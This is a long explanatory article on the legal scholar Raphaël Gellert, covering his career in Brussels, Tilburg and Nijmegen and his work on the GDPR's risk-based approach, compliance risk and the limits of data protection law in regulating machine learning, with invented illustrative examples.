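# Raphaël Gellert: legal scholar of risk, data protection and AI regulation

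## His career from Brussels to Nijmegen, and the law he studies

Raphaël Gellert is a legal scholar who works on data protection, the branch of European law that governs what organisations may do with information about people. He received his doctorate in Brussels in 2017 and is now an assistant professor of ICT and private law at Radboud University in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands. He is best known for his work on the risk-based approach to data protection, which adjusts an organisation's legal duties to the danger that its use of data poses to people. The EU built part of that approach into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Oxford University Press published Gellert's book, *The risk-based approach to data protection*, in 2020.

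People outside universities also seek his views on this topic. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, invited him as the guest for its podcast episode *The risk-based approach under the data protection reform*. The Brussels laboratory d.pia.lab assigned a 2018 article of his as the essential reading for a seminar, announced in *Non-objective risk to a right*. This is weaker evidence of outside interest, because he helped found the laboratory. He has since written on machine learning and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and he now works mostly on the digital economy.

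### Brussels, 2010 to 2017

Gellert joined LSTS, the research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), on 1 June 2010, according to *Raphaël Maurice Gellert*, his entry in the Belgian research directory researchportal.be. The group's lawyers read widely outside law, and he did so more than most. His doctorate analysed data protection law using risk and regulation studies, according to *Raphael Gellert*, the LSTS biography of him. Those fields study how authorities deal with hazards such as chemicals or financial collapse, and whether the rules change what firms do. A lawyer who starts from them will want to know how an organisation is supposed to carry out a rule, as well as what the rule means.

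The senior figure of these years was Serge Gutwirth, a VUB professor of human rights, comparative law and legal theory. He was an editor of *Reinventing Data Protection?*, a book from the annual Brussels conference on Computers, Privacy and Data Protection, and supervised Gellert's thesis with Paul De Hert. The thesis traced the roots of the risk-based approach and drew lessons from other fields that had tried it. Brussels Privacy Hub, a VUB research centre, announced the defence for 15 June 2017, the day Gellert's membership of the law faculty ended. The examiners included Veerle Heyvaert of the London School of Economics, who writes on environmental regulation; Daniel Le Métayer, a computer scientist at Inria, the French computing institute; and Ronald Leenes of Tilburg University, where Gellert was about to go.

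By then the two men had already published together. In *The legal construction of privacy and data protection*, Gellert and Gutwirth (2013) argued that privacy and data protection are separate rights that differ in form and substance but can overlap. They applied the distinction to body scanners, human enhancement technologies and genome sequencing, examining in each case the scope of each right, the role of consent and how a court would test whether an intrusion is proportionate. For example, a scanner that shows a guard the outline of a traveller's body intrudes on privacy even if nobody can identify the traveller, whereas data protection law applies only to information about an identifiable person. The distinction returns in Gellert's later work, because measuring a risk to people's rights requires knowing which right is at stake.

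Gutwirth also led "A Risk for a Right?", a research project on that problem that ran from January 2015 to December 2018 with money from FWO, the Flemish research council. Niels van Dijk was its co-promotor and Gellert its collaborator. As part of the project, van Dijk and Gellert wrote the article *A risk to a right?* (2016) with Kjetil Rommetveit. The draft GDPR was about to make organisations assess "risks to the rights and freedoms" of people, and the three warned that merging the concepts of risk and right could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. They suggested learning from environmental governance and from the courts, which relate risks to rights differently.

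In November 2015, Gellert and others from the same circle founded the Brussels Laboratory for Data Protection & Privacy Impact Assessments (d.pia.lab) as part of LSTS. An impact assessment is a study, done before a project begins, of how the project could affect people or something else that society values. The laboratory researches how to do these studies well, trains people in them and advises policymakers. Gellert was third author on its first policy brief, *Data protection impact assessments in the European Union* (Kloza, van Dijk and colleagues, 2017). The brief recommended ways to supplement the GDPR's new duty to carry out such assessments so that it would protect individuals better.

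Gellert and van Dijk chaired a workshop discussion that showed some of the difficulty, and Brussels Privacy Hub published a summary of it. The audience argued over whether the public should take part in assessments and how the older privacy impact assessment differs from the GDPR's. People seemed to agree that the GDPR's version is limited to compliance. If that is right, an organisation can complete the assessment properly and still miss a harm that no rule covers.

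All of this work draws on environmental law. A 1985 EU directive required developers of large construction projects to study the environmental effects first, long before data protection lawyers took up impact assessments. Environmental lawyers also use the precautionary principle, which lets an authority act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established whether the harm is real. Gellert combined both ideas in 2012, four years before the GDPR, when he and Dariusz Kloza took what they called a precautionary approach to whether an organisation can lower its civil liability by carrying out a privacy impact assessment. In 2015, with Eugenio Mantovani and De Hert, he proposed a "precautionary tool chest" as the basis for better EU rules on nanomaterials, which are substances engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre whose health effects are often uncertain.

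In a 2016 paper, Gellert argued that nobody can deal adequately with the privacy and data protection risks of smart grids while overlooking their environmental side, a position stated in the paper's title. Smart grids are electricity networks whose meters report household consumption at short intervals, and the readings can reveal when people are at home. There is a good legal reason to take his argument seriously, because data protection law allows only the processing that a purpose makes necessary, and the purpose of a smart meter is largely to save energy. Whether quarter-hourly readings are necessary therefore depends partly on how much energy they save.

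### Tilburg and Nijmegen

After the defence, Gellert stayed in Brussels briefly as a postdoctoral researcher at LSTS, the affiliation he gave in *On Risk, Balancing, and Data Protection* (2017), a reply to the legal scholar Bart van der Sloot. He then took another postdoctoral position, at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), to work on the regulation of algorithms. He probably moved before spring 2018, since Tilburg's repository holds his April 2018 article, *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation*.

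In Tilburg he joined INFO-LEG, a project funded by the European Research Council that ran from March 2017 to February 2022. Tilburg University's *INFO-LEG* lists Nadezhda Purtova as principal investigator and Gellert as one of the researchers. Purtova wrote her doctorate on property rights in personal data and is now a professor at Utrecht University. Data protection law protects people when information relates to an identifiable person. Purtova suspected that this foundation was unsound, because modern analysis can turn almost anything into such information. The project's summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, gives the example of someone who cannot get a mortgage or insurance because of their grocery shopping, and concludes that "a law regulating everything is meaningless". The researchers planned to compare how law, economics and information studies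 understand information, build a taxonomy from the comparison, and test whether another notion in it could replace identifiability as the trigger for protection.

Gellert continued to study the concept of information after he left Tilburg. Hallinan and Gellert (2020) pointed out in *The Concept of 'Information'* that the GDPR relies on the word without defining it. Gellert (2022) compared the legal usage with that of machine learning in *Comparing definitions of data and information in data protection law*.

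The date of his move to Nijmegen is unclear, but he was an assistant professor at Radboud by 20 February 2020, when he spoke under that title at a conference in Zagreb, according to the programme from DZIV, Croatia's intellectual property office. His slides, *Building European data economy in the Digital Single Market*, credit INFO-LEG's grant, so he was evidently still working on Purtova's project after the move.

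In the talk, Gellert leaned towards disagreeing with the project that paid for it. Since 2018 the EU has had a separate regulation for the free flow of non-personal data, which was meant to cover machine-generated data, among other things. Gellert thought the distinction between data under this regulation and personal data under the GDPR could not be maintained. He cited research on re-identification, including a study from 2000 in which a postcode, a date of birth and a gender were enough to identify 87 per cent of the US population. By 2019 researchers put the figure at 99.98 per cent of Americans for any dataset with fifteen demographic attributes. He also asked what purpose the second regulation served, since the Commission's own guidance applies the GDPR to the whole dataset when personal and non-personal data are inextricably linked. Under the heading "What if?" he floated a single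 regime for all data, compatible with the GDPR by default.

In her project, Purtova saw the law's enormous scope as what would make it fail. Gellert accepts that scope and suggests extending it. A law that covers all data could perhaps still work if its duties were lighter where less is at stake. That would bring back risk, his older subject, but the slides don't go that far.

At Radboud he belongs to the Radboud Business Law Institute and to the iHub, an interdisciplinary centre. A CPDP speaker biography gives the centre's name as the interdisciplinary Hub for Security, Privacy and Data Governance, and lists Gellert as still an affiliated researcher at LSTS. By 2022, when the centre received an Ammodo Science Award, it was called the Interdisciplinary Hub for Digitalization and Society. It studies which public values, including privacy and meaningful work, come under pressure in a digital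 society, and builds technology meant to protect them. Its staff list includes software developers and an interaction designer as well as lawyers.

In September 2024 he joined the Radboud Young Academy, as the university announced in *Raphaël Gellert appointed as member of Radboud Young Academy*. The academy is open to staff who received their doctorate two to ten years earlier, and it advises on education and research policy, sometimes unprompted. His Radboud University staff profile, *Dr R.M. Gellert (Raphaël)*, gives dark patterns (interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make) as an example of his current research.

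### The law behind the work

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive. A directive requires each member state to pass its own law, while a regulation applies directly across the EU, so one text replaced separate national laws. Shortly before the GDPR applied, Böröcz, then a d.pia.lab researcher, wrote in *Risk to the right to the protection of personal data* that he expected stricter obligations for organisations. He counted the wider use of a risk-based approach among the novelties.

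The GDPR protects only personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A supermarket's list of purchases under a loyalty card number is personal data even with no name on it, if someone could trace the holder by means they are reasonably likely to use. Information can relate to a person through its content, the purpose for which someone uses it, or its effect on the person. The EU's Court of Justice is still working out the limits of the definition, and Lundström and Slokenberga follow its case law up to the recent judgments in *IAB Europe* and *SRB* in *Evolution of Personal Data in the Court of Justice's Case Law*.

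The chain is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed and is legally responsible for the processing. It needs a legal ground for processing the data, such as the customer's consent. It must also respect a set of general principles, two of which matter most for Gellert's work. Purpose limitation means the chain must specify its purposes when it collects the data and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with them. If it collected purchase data to offer discounts, it cannot simply pass them to a health insurer that wants to set premiums. Data minimisation means the chain may process only the data its purpose requires, so it may not record a customer's religion for a discount scheme. Customers also have rights, including the right to obtain a copy of their data.

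These duties apply to every controller, but Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment only where the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. If the chain wanted to infer illnesses from what its customers buy, it would first have to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to deal with them. If the risk would stay high despite those measures, Article 36 would require the chain to consult the supervisory authority before starting. The rights and freedoms to be considered include more than data protection. A Brussels Privacy Hub event on health apps in May 2017 also covered stigmatisation and discrimination as subjects for such an assessment.

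Lawyers describe the two kinds of duty as two styles of regulation. A rights-based approach sets fixed principles and individual rights that apply whatever the risk. A corner shop with forty loyalty cards owes its customers a copy of their data just as the chain does. A risk-based approach matches duties to the level of risk, so the chain, which predicts illnesses, has to do far more than the shop. In the GDPR, this approach also shifts work to the controller, which does much of the assessing. An official sees the result only in some cases.

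The GDPR contains both, and lawyers disagree about how they fit together. Much depends on what a controller may do once it has judged a risk to be low. If it may only keep fewer records and skip the formal assessment, its customers' rights are as strong as before. If it may also loosen purpose limitation or data minimisation, the strength of those rights depends on a risk estimate made by the organisation that profits from the data.

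## Risk and rights in data protection: the doctorate and the 2020 book

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data. It requires that data be processed fairly and for specified purposes, and that an independent authority check compliance. In the debates around the GDPR, supporters of a risk-based approach thought the traditional principles could not cope with profiling and big data. They wanted organisations to decide on each use of data by weighing its benefits and harms. Critics replied that a fundamental right cannot depend on such a calculation. Managing a risk means accepting part of it if the benefits are large enough, but a company that processes a customer's data without a legal ground violates her right even if she never suffers any harm. In *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk*, Gellert (2017) described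 this conflict as the main criticism of the approach.

### Three articles, 2015 and 2016

Gellert began closer to the critics. In *Data protection* (2015), he treated data protection law as a way of regulating risks. The classical explanation was based on informational privacy, meaning people's control over information about themselves. Seen as risk regulation, the ban on collecting more data than a purpose requires looks rather like a speed limit, which lowers the chance of an accident without requiring proof that a particular driver would have caused one.

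He suspected that the risk-based approach went further and marked a move to regulation *through* risk, where the law works through organisations' own risk management. He called this "the risk management of everything", discussed its dangers and offered the precautionary principle as an alternative. Under that principle, an authority could, for instance, hold back a new kind of profiling without the estimate of its effects that a risk manager would first need. Gellert's answers on how precaution would work in data protection were tentative.

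Gellert's 2016 article with van Dijk and Rommetveit, *A risk to a right?*, was also critical. It warned about merging risk and rights, and raised the possibility that the new impact assessments would themselves endanger privacy and data protection.

Gellert then argued, in *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016), that the rights-based and risk-based approaches are much more alike than people thought. Both manage the risks of data processing by weighing the competing interests twice, with safeguards (measures to reduce the risk) attached to the second weighing. They differ in timing, since a risk-based approach does the weighing afresh for each case, while a rights-based approach does it once and for all at the outset. For example, the rule that a shop must delete purchase records it no longer needs reflects a judgement about risk that lawmakers made in advance.

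Gellert's articles address different questions, so he did not really contradict himself. In 2015 he asked whether risk management should become the means of regulating. With van Dijk and Rommetveit he asked what would happen to the concept of a right, and in *We Have Always Managed Risks* he asked whether the rights-based and risk-based approaches were opposites. One can think that both approaches manage risks and still prefer that the legislature manage them.

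His attitude did change, though. The full title of the 2017 paper ends with "and Why it's Not a Bad Thing", and none of the chapter titles in Gellert's book mention precaution. The most likely reason is that he was now judging a milder approach. In *We Have Always Managed Risks* he had described one that replaces principles such as data minimisation with risk analysis. The GDPR kept those principles. In 2017 Gellert explained that the EU had followed the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which national data protection authorities then met, and had limited the risk-based approach to compliance. He could accept this limited version without abandoning much of his earlier position.

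### From command and control to meta-regulation

The book expands and updates the thesis, according to a 2022 review by Jan Tomíšek, a Czech attorney and doctoral student (*Gellert, R.: The Risk-Based Approach to Data Protection*). After a chapter on the basic concepts of risk and regulation, Gellert describes data protection law as command-and-control regulation, in which the law prescribes what organisations must do and authorities punish those that don't.

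Regulation scholars often identify the same problems with this. In his University of Lille doctoral thesis, *Personal data breaches*, Luis Enríquez Álvarez (2024) follows Julia Black in listing poorly targeted rules, rigidity, enforcement that is too weak or too harsh, and unintended consequences. Data protection is an obvious target for the criticism of rigidity. Its core principles largely go back to the mainframe computers of the early 1970s, as Yeung and Bygrave (2021) point out in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*. A duty to specify the purpose at the time of collection suited an office that filled in one form for one register, but it suits an online shop less well if the shop finds a new use for its records every month.

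Gellert sees the risk-based approach as a move to meta-regulation, a model he takes from regulation scholars. The law sets the goals, and the organisation, under supervision, designs its own standards and decides how to meet them. Under command and control, an inspector checks whether a shop has followed the rule. Under meta-regulation, she also checks whether the shop has a good way of finding and dealing with its own problems. Gellert therefore discusses data protection as part of corporate governance, alongside the other risks a company manages. Tomíšek welcomes this because many organisations still handle data protection risks separately from the rest.

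Several provisions of the GDPR fit the model. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the principles and for being able to prove that it does. Article 24 requires it to take measures appropriate to the context of the processing and the risks to people. Article 25 extends this to the design of systems, so a shop ordering new till software should consider what it will record before buying it. Article 35 adds the impact assessment.

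Pure meta-regulation would let the shop assess its risks and choose whatever measures it liked, but the GDPR requires it, at any level of risk, to inform its customers and respect the general principles, which also limit how long it may keep data. Gellert concludes that the controller may choose how to carry out these duties but not whether to. A corner shop can perhaps inform its customers with a notice by the till, and a chain with an app will need something more elaborate, but both must inform them. He thinks the need to protect a fundamental right can justify these minimum duties. He also wants lawyers to examine each principle critically, since some may be less universal than they seem.

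Others made much the same distinction. CIPL (2016), an industry-backed policy centre, wrote that individuals' rights apply in full whatever the risk and that only an organisation's compliance measures vary. Yeung and Bygrave, who cite Gellert's book, describe the GDPR as a hybrid of command, meta-regulation and regulation by design. They say most European lawmakers believed that the old principles remained sound and needed only small changes. This would explain why the GDPR kept so much command regulation.

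### Compliance risk

Gellert's most distinctive claim concerns which risk an impact assessment should measure. He argues that if the assessment helps a controller choose how, rather than whether, to carry out the data protection principles, then the risk to measure is that the controller will fail to carry them out. He calls this compliance risk. In the 2017 paper he defined it as the chance that the processing will not comply with the GDPR, together with the severity of that failure. He treats harm to people as a consequence of non-compliance. He made the same claim in his 2018 article, where he summed up the relation as "the lower the compliance the higher the consequences" for people's rights, and again in the book.

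Article 35 requires a study of the risks to people's "rights and freedoms". Claudia Quelle, a legal scholar later at Tilburg, had observed in 2015 that this seems to separate respecting the principles from reducing those risks. Gellert asked what the rights and freedoms could then mean, and how reducing the risks to them would differ from protecting people's data. He argued that the two are linked because poor compliance leads to violations of people's rights, which the controller has to take into account when it decides whether to go ahead.

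For example, suppose a shop bases its loyalty discount on each customer's yearly spending. It needs only the yearly totals, but it keeps every itemised receipt for five years. To assess the risk, it scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 and multiplies them, a common method that the GDPR does not prescribe.

If the shop assesses the risk as one of harm, the danger is that somebody learns from the receipts that a customer is ill. The shop rates this as fairly unlikely (2) but serious (3), and multiplies the two to get a score of 6. It then restricts access to the database but keeps the receipts, which lowers the likelihood to 1 and the score to 3.

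In a compliance risk assessment, the risk is that the shop breaks the principle of data minimisation. It is almost certainly doing so already, so the likelihood is 4. The severity is still 3, because the worst consequence of the breach is the same exposure of an illness, and the score is therefore 12. Restricting access would not lower the likelihood, because the shop would still hold data it doesn't need. To lower it, the shop has to delete the receipts and keep the totals.

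Now suppose the shop gives its largest discounts to its biggest spenders, so that poorer customers pay more for the same food. It has told everyone how the scheme works, has their consent and uses only the totals.

| Practice (invented) | Assessed as | Event | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping itemised receipts | Risk of harm | Someone learns of an illness | 2 | 3 | 6 |
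| Keeping itemised receipts | Compliance risk | Shop breaks data minimisation | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Best discounts for big spenders | Risk of harm | Poorer customers pay more | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Best discounts for big spenders | Compliance risk | Shop breaks a GDPR rule | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With the receipts, the compliance reading protects customers better, and Gellert values it because it upholds the principles in every situation. With the discounts, it almost misses the harm. A defender could reply that the GDPR also requires fair processing, and that these discounts may be unfair. But then the assessor has to judge the harm before knowing whether there is a breach, which reverses the order Gellert proposes.

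### Objections

The wording of Article 35 is the most direct problem for him. The article refers to a risk "to the rights and freedoms of natural persons" and never to a risk of non-compliance. It also lists the assessment of necessity and proportionality separately from the assessment of risks. Necessity and proportionality are largely questions of compliance, so the risk assessment would add little if it measured compliance too.

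Kloza, a former co-author of Gellert's, D'hulst and Aouadi reject the compliance reading in *What could possibly go wrong?* (2025). They complain that people frequently confuse a risk to rights with a risk of non-compliance. Citing Katerina Demetzou, they agree that limiting the first to the second goes against both the wording and the role of the concept. The GDPR's own examples of harm, such as discrimination, identity theft and financial loss, all happen to people. Part of their criticism does not apply to Gellert, however, because they describe compliance risk as a danger to the controller, which may face fines, claims for compensation or a loss of reputation. In Gellert's version, the consequences that matter are those for the customers.

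The GDPR's recitals, the numbered opening paragraphs that explain its purposes, also give him some support. Recital 84 presents the impact assessment as a way to enhance compliance. Under Recital 74, which the Weizenbaum Institute's *The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR* reproduces, the measures a controller uses to achieve and demonstrate compliance should take account of the risk to people's rights. These passages are good evidence that the assessment serves compliance, but they don't establish that it measures compliance, so the critics have the better case on the wording. At the end of the 2018 article, however, Gellert called the way the GDPR defines risk "somewhat irrelevant", because the method and the type of risk at work in it matter more.

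Quelle (2017), in *The ‘Risk Revolution’ in EU Data Protection Law*, disputed the distinction between how and whether controllers must comply. Quelle argued that if the law requires controllers to adjust their measures to the risk, their legal obligations do not stay the same. A controller may use its risk assessment to do more than the rules require, but it may also use it to question whether a rule makes sense in a particular case. The conflict is clearest in Chapter III of the GDPR, because the individual rights there do not vary with risk.

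Gellert's answer, which he had given some months earlier and kept in the book, is that the principles always hold and risk affects only how the controller applies them. This works well enough for the rights in Chapter III, since a low risk does not allow the shop to refuse a customer a copy of her data. It works less well for duties that contain words like "necessary" or "appropriate". The shop might have a good reason to keep receipts for a while, judge the risk to be low and choose five years when one might be enough. It is then hard to say whether the shop has chosen how to limit storage or has decided not to limit it. Quelle seems right that the content of such a duty changes with the risk, and the shop makes the first estimate of that risk.

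Gellert's exchange with Bart van der Sloot concerned balancing, on which *We Have Always Managed Risks* depends. Van der Sloot was a senior researcher at Tilburg and managing editor of the *European Data Protection Law Review*, which published that article. In *The Practical and Theoretical Problems with ‘Balancing’* (2016), he connected balancing with utilitarianism and "the redundancy of the human rights framework". The usual worry is that if people may weigh a right against benefits, it becomes one interest among others, and a large enough benefit will override it. Gellert responded to him in the journal in 2017, and van der Sloot, evidently not satisfied, replied in the same issue with *Ten Questions about Balancing*.

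*We Have Always Managed Risks* contains at least part of a defence. If lawmakers have done the balancing in advance, a controller cannot reopen it whenever it finds a profitable use for data. But one of the GDPR's legal grounds lets a controller process data without consent for its own legitimate interests, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh them. The controller does this weighing itself, though an authority or a court can overrule it.

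### The limits he admits, and the reception

The scores in the loyalty example look more exact than they are. Gellert stresses that the assessor decides which risks to consider and then gives them weights, often without an objective basis. Kloza and colleagues also think nobody can fully achieve the objective assessment the GDPR calls for, because likelihood and severity are ambiguous and some dangers are unknown. The judgement starts before the scoring. As *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains, the controller itself assesses whether the risk is high enough to require an impact assessment, although the GDPR presumes a high risk in three cases.

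Gellert also doubts that controllers are always best equipped to judge the risks of what they do. Tomíšek adds from practice that many have neither the expertise nor the money. Yeung and Bygrave likewise report that small and medium-sized firms have serious difficulty understanding the GDPR and have to buy advice. Gellert is also cautious because authorities in the financial sector applied and enforced the approach too liberally, with bad results. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, supervisors let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

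Much therefore depends on the authorities. *A Personal data Value at Risk Approach* (2024), which adopts the book's account of meta-regulation, warns that the model can easily fail if authorities do not check how controllers manage risk. There are some signs that they do. Kloza and colleagues report that the Dutch authority fined the national police in 2022 for using camera cars in Rotterdam to catch people breaking social distancing rules without first carrying out an impact assessment. The Belgian authority fined two airports the same year because their assessments were inadequate. The Belgian cases are better evidence for meta-regulation, since an authority can spot a missing assessment without knowing anything about risk.

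Enríquez Álvarez, whose thesis jury included Gellert, defends the compliance reading but adds an argument Gellert did not make. He argues that organisations cannot quantify the harm a data breach does to people and should instead calculate their own likely losses from the fines that authorities have already imposed. This makes the numbers less arbitrary, but it also brings back the danger to the controller that Kloza and colleagues had in mind. If authorities seldom fined small shops, the shop in the example could give its five years of receipts a severity of 1, however badly the exposure of an illness would hurt the customer.

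In his review, Tomíšek recommends the book to academics and practitioners and finds its argument for compliance risk convincing. He also approves of the book's closing idea that the rights-based and risk-based approaches may become hard to tell apart in practice and may differ mainly in the ideas behind them. *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025) goes further and calls the debate itself questionable, because controllers must evaluate risks by their impact on rights. The closing idea holds up fairly well for the GDPR as Gellert reads it, since the shop has to delete its receipts under either approach. It would not hold for the kind of risk-based approach he described in 2016, which replaces the principles with risk analysis and would let the shop keep the receipts if it locked the database.

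## Why he thinks data protection law fails to regulate machine learning

In his book, Gellert accepted the GDPR's principles and asked how controllers should carry them out. In an article in *Regulation & Governance* (published online the same year and in print in 2022), he doubted whether those principles could regulate machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. The article is based on results of Purtova's INFO-LEG project. Gellert argues that the problem arises because data protection lawyers and machine learning specialists use the word "information" in different senses.

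### From stored records to new knowledge

European data protection law dates from the 1970s, when computers mostly stored and retrieved records. Frits Hondius, one of the field's founders, observed in 1975 that most of the new laws set out their rules in the order in which a computer handled personal information. Gellert thinks this is still true of the GDPR. Its definition of processing, which includes recording, storing, consulting, disclosing and erasing data, almost matches a 1980 definition of information science.

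In such a system, information is knowledge that somebody already has and passes on. When a clerk looks up a customer's address, the screen shows a fact that a colleague typed in earlier, and the clerk interprets it. Gellert argues that the GDPR's concept of personal data and its safeguards both rest on this logic of communication. Data minimisation, purpose limitation and storage limits all restrict the amount of processing, on the assumption that using less data does less harm.

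For machine learning specialists, a piece of data is one feature of a thing. A dataset represents a book by its author, title, price, page count and so on, and it represents a person in a similar way. Information is the same features once someone has organised them for a task. Gellert takes this distinction from the management theorist Russell Ackoff, who in 1989 described a hierarchy running from data through information and knowledge to wisdom. The features become meaningful through their arrangement in a table, whether or not anybody reads it. People arrange them to produce knowledge that nobody had before.

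Gellert concludes that the law controls the flow of data but does not address the learning. Others had already made similar complaints. Katja de Vries wrote that no informational right had ever dealt with "a profiling algorithm as a profiling algorithm". Seda Gürses and Joris van Hoboken argued that consent and purpose limitation assume that developers plan software in advance, whereas firms now keep adjusting it as data come in. Gellert's own contribution is to explain the problem in terms of definitions.

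That explanation is hard to establish. Tax lawyers and economists define income differently, yet governments still tax it. The GDPR also defines profiling as using personal data to evaluate a person, including predicting their health or performance at work, for example, so its drafters were clearly thinking of more than looking up records. The claim about safeguards is easier to test, because one can apply them to an example.

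### The publisher's invoices

Gellert takes his example from a 1996 textbook on data mining by Pieter Adriaans and Dolf Zantinge. A magazine publisher wants to find groups of similar readers so that it can target its advertising. For instance, it wants to know whether people interested in cars also tend to be interested in comics.

The publisher starts with its invoices, which list each customer's number, name, address, magazine and subscription date. After correcting misspellings and false entries, it adds dates of birth, incomes, amounts of credit, and whether each customer owns a car or a house. The result is too detailed to show useful patterns, so the publisher recodes it. It groups birth dates into ten-year age classes and addresses into four area codes. It scales incomes down to the same order of magnitude as the age classes, and numbers subscription dates by month, from 1 for January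 2011 to 24 for December 2012.

The table still has one row for every transaction. In the last step, the publisher gives each reader a single row, with a 1 for each magazine she takes and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose a woman of 38 subscribes to the car magazine and the comic but not to the one about houses. Her row now shows an age class, people in their thirties, an area code and the entries 1, 1 and 0. For Gellert, the data have now fully become information in the machine learning sense.

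He does not take the GDPR's principles through these steps himself, but the table below does so for the two that matter most.

| Step | Purpose limitation | Data minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the invoices | Is marketing compatible with billing? | Does marketing need every item? |
| Adding income, credit and ownership | Why did the source collect these data? | Does the publisher need them? |
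| Recoding ages and addresses | No new question | Satisfied, since there is less detail |
| One row per reader | No new question | No new question, since nothing is added |
| Finding the patterns | Limits the aim, hardly the method | Limits the inputs, not the patterns |

The recoding is the best support for Gellert's case. Replacing an exact birth date with an age class makes the patterns visible. It also counts as an improvement under data minimisation, and for some purposes it is one. A lawyer who considered only the amount of personal detail would therefore conclude that the publisher was becoming less harmful, even though it was getting better at profiling its readers.

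The principles have more effect before the learning starts. If the publisher may not use invoices for marketing, it has no data to learn from. The GDPR also lets any customer object to direct marketing, including related profiling, and the publisher must then stop using her data for that purpose. Minimisation is a weaker limit when the publisher adds data such as income, because the publisher often cannot tell whether income helps to predict taste in magazines until it has tried. So the law can prevent the learning altogether, but it gives much less guidance on how to do it well. This is a narrower failure than the one Gellert describes.

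### Article 22 and the stages of machine learning

Article 22 of the GDPR governs decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It would seldom apply to the publisher's advertisements, but it does apply to a lender that lets software refuse loans. The lender may do this only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. Gellert adds a right to an explanation, which lawyers have long disputed because the GDPR mentions it only in a recital.

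He objects that these safeguards come too late. He relies on the American scholars David Lehr and Paul Ohm, who in 2017 divided machine learning into eight stages. Developers define the problem, collect data, clean it, review summary statistics, split the data into training and test sets, choose a type of model, train it, and deploy it. Lehr and Ohm call the first seven stages "playing with the data" and the eighth the "running model". Gellert agrees with them that the safeguards apply only to the eighth.

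Suppose the lender's developers decide at the first stage that anyone who has ever paid a bill late counts as a bad borrower. An applicant whom the software refuses for this reason can ask an employee to review her case. The employee will probably apply the same definition, and Article 22 gives the applicant no say in that definition.

Other parts of the GDPR apply at an earlier stage than Article 22, however. In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) point out that a developer needs a legal ground to train a model on personal data and should tell people that it intends to do so, and that people can usually object or withdraw consent. They place the gap after training, before anyone has decided how to use the model. In that period, on the usual view, people have no data protection rights over the model.

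Gellert illustrates his objection with discrimination. In its guidelines on Article 22, the Article 29 Working Party attributed discrimination to errors or bias in the data or in the automated decision-making, and recommended frequent checks of the datasets. Following Lehr and Ohm, Gellert replies that a model can discriminate even if its data are free of bias, because of overfitting. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training examples as well as real patterns, so it does worse on new cases. (He links this to the "free lunch theorem", but the theorem usually known by that name is a different result, that no learning method is best for all possible problems.)

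An overfitted model does not necessarily discriminate. A lender might train a model on accurate records from a representative sample of 10,000 past borrowers, including 500 from a minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population. If the overfitted model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of reliable borrowers in both groups, it is a bad model but treats the groups alike. It discriminates if it wrongly refuses 10 per cent of reliable borrowers in the majority and 20 per cent in the minority. This is quite plausible, because with only 500 minority examples the model is more likely to fit patterns that arose by chance.

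Gellert's example therefore works only when the errors fall unevenly between the two groups. A check of the dataset would miss the problem, so the lender would have to compare the groups' error rates on borrowers the model had not seen. Recital 71 of the GDPR partly addresses this, since it states that controllers should use appropriate statistical procedures for profiling and prevent discriminatory effects. But a recital is not binding by itself, and this one does not specify a test.

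Gellert wants new principles for what he calls knowledge technology, as opposed to information technology. Since the first data protection laws followed the steps of a 1970s computer, he suggests that new rules could follow Ackoff's hierarchy. People might be able to anticipate the profiles that others will build and apply to them. He also suggests possible requirements for the structure of a dataset and for how developers analyse it, or even a radical reinterpretation of personal data. He leaves open whether such rules belong in data protection, consumer or anti-discrimination law, or in the law on scientific research, which already covers anonymous data.

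He calls these proposals "mere suggestions", and they are too general to assess as a programme. The idea of rules for the analysis itself is the most promising, because a duty to compare error rates across groups before deployment would directly address his example. The AI Act later set requirements for the training data of high-risk systems.

### Two roles for one word

Hallinan and Gellert took a different approach in their August 2020 article. They argued that "information" has two roles in the GDPR. It helps determine whether the law applies, and it is what the law's duties are about. They also tried to work out what lawmakers had in mind when giving people a right to a copy of their data.

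Courts read the word "information" very broadly when deciding whether data protection law applies. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that it includes opinions and assessments. Hallinan and Gellert would include the DNA in a blood sample. The Article 29 Working Party had considered such samples a source of information rather than information itself, but the European Court of Human Rights has treated them as personal data.

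The duties assume a narrower kind of information, which Hallinan and Gellert call social facts, such as a person's address or diagnosis. A controller normally explains its processing to people once, at the beginning, and they are supposed to understand the consequences. Hallinan and Gellert see this as difficult when the data still need interpretation, because the relevant facts emerge only during the processing, after the explanation, and can change as methods improve. For example, a laboratory that stores a woman's genome can check it for the mutation that causes Huntington's disease. If scientists later learn to read other conditions from it, nobody could have told her about them when she gave the sample.

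The two authors argue that people judge a purpose by the facts involved, so it would not be enough for the laboratory to state its purpose. Hearing that a company will use your data for advertising means something different when the company has inferred that you are pregnant than when it knows you like gardening. This seems right, and it is a stronger argument than the one in Gellert's own article because it identifies which duties fail and why.

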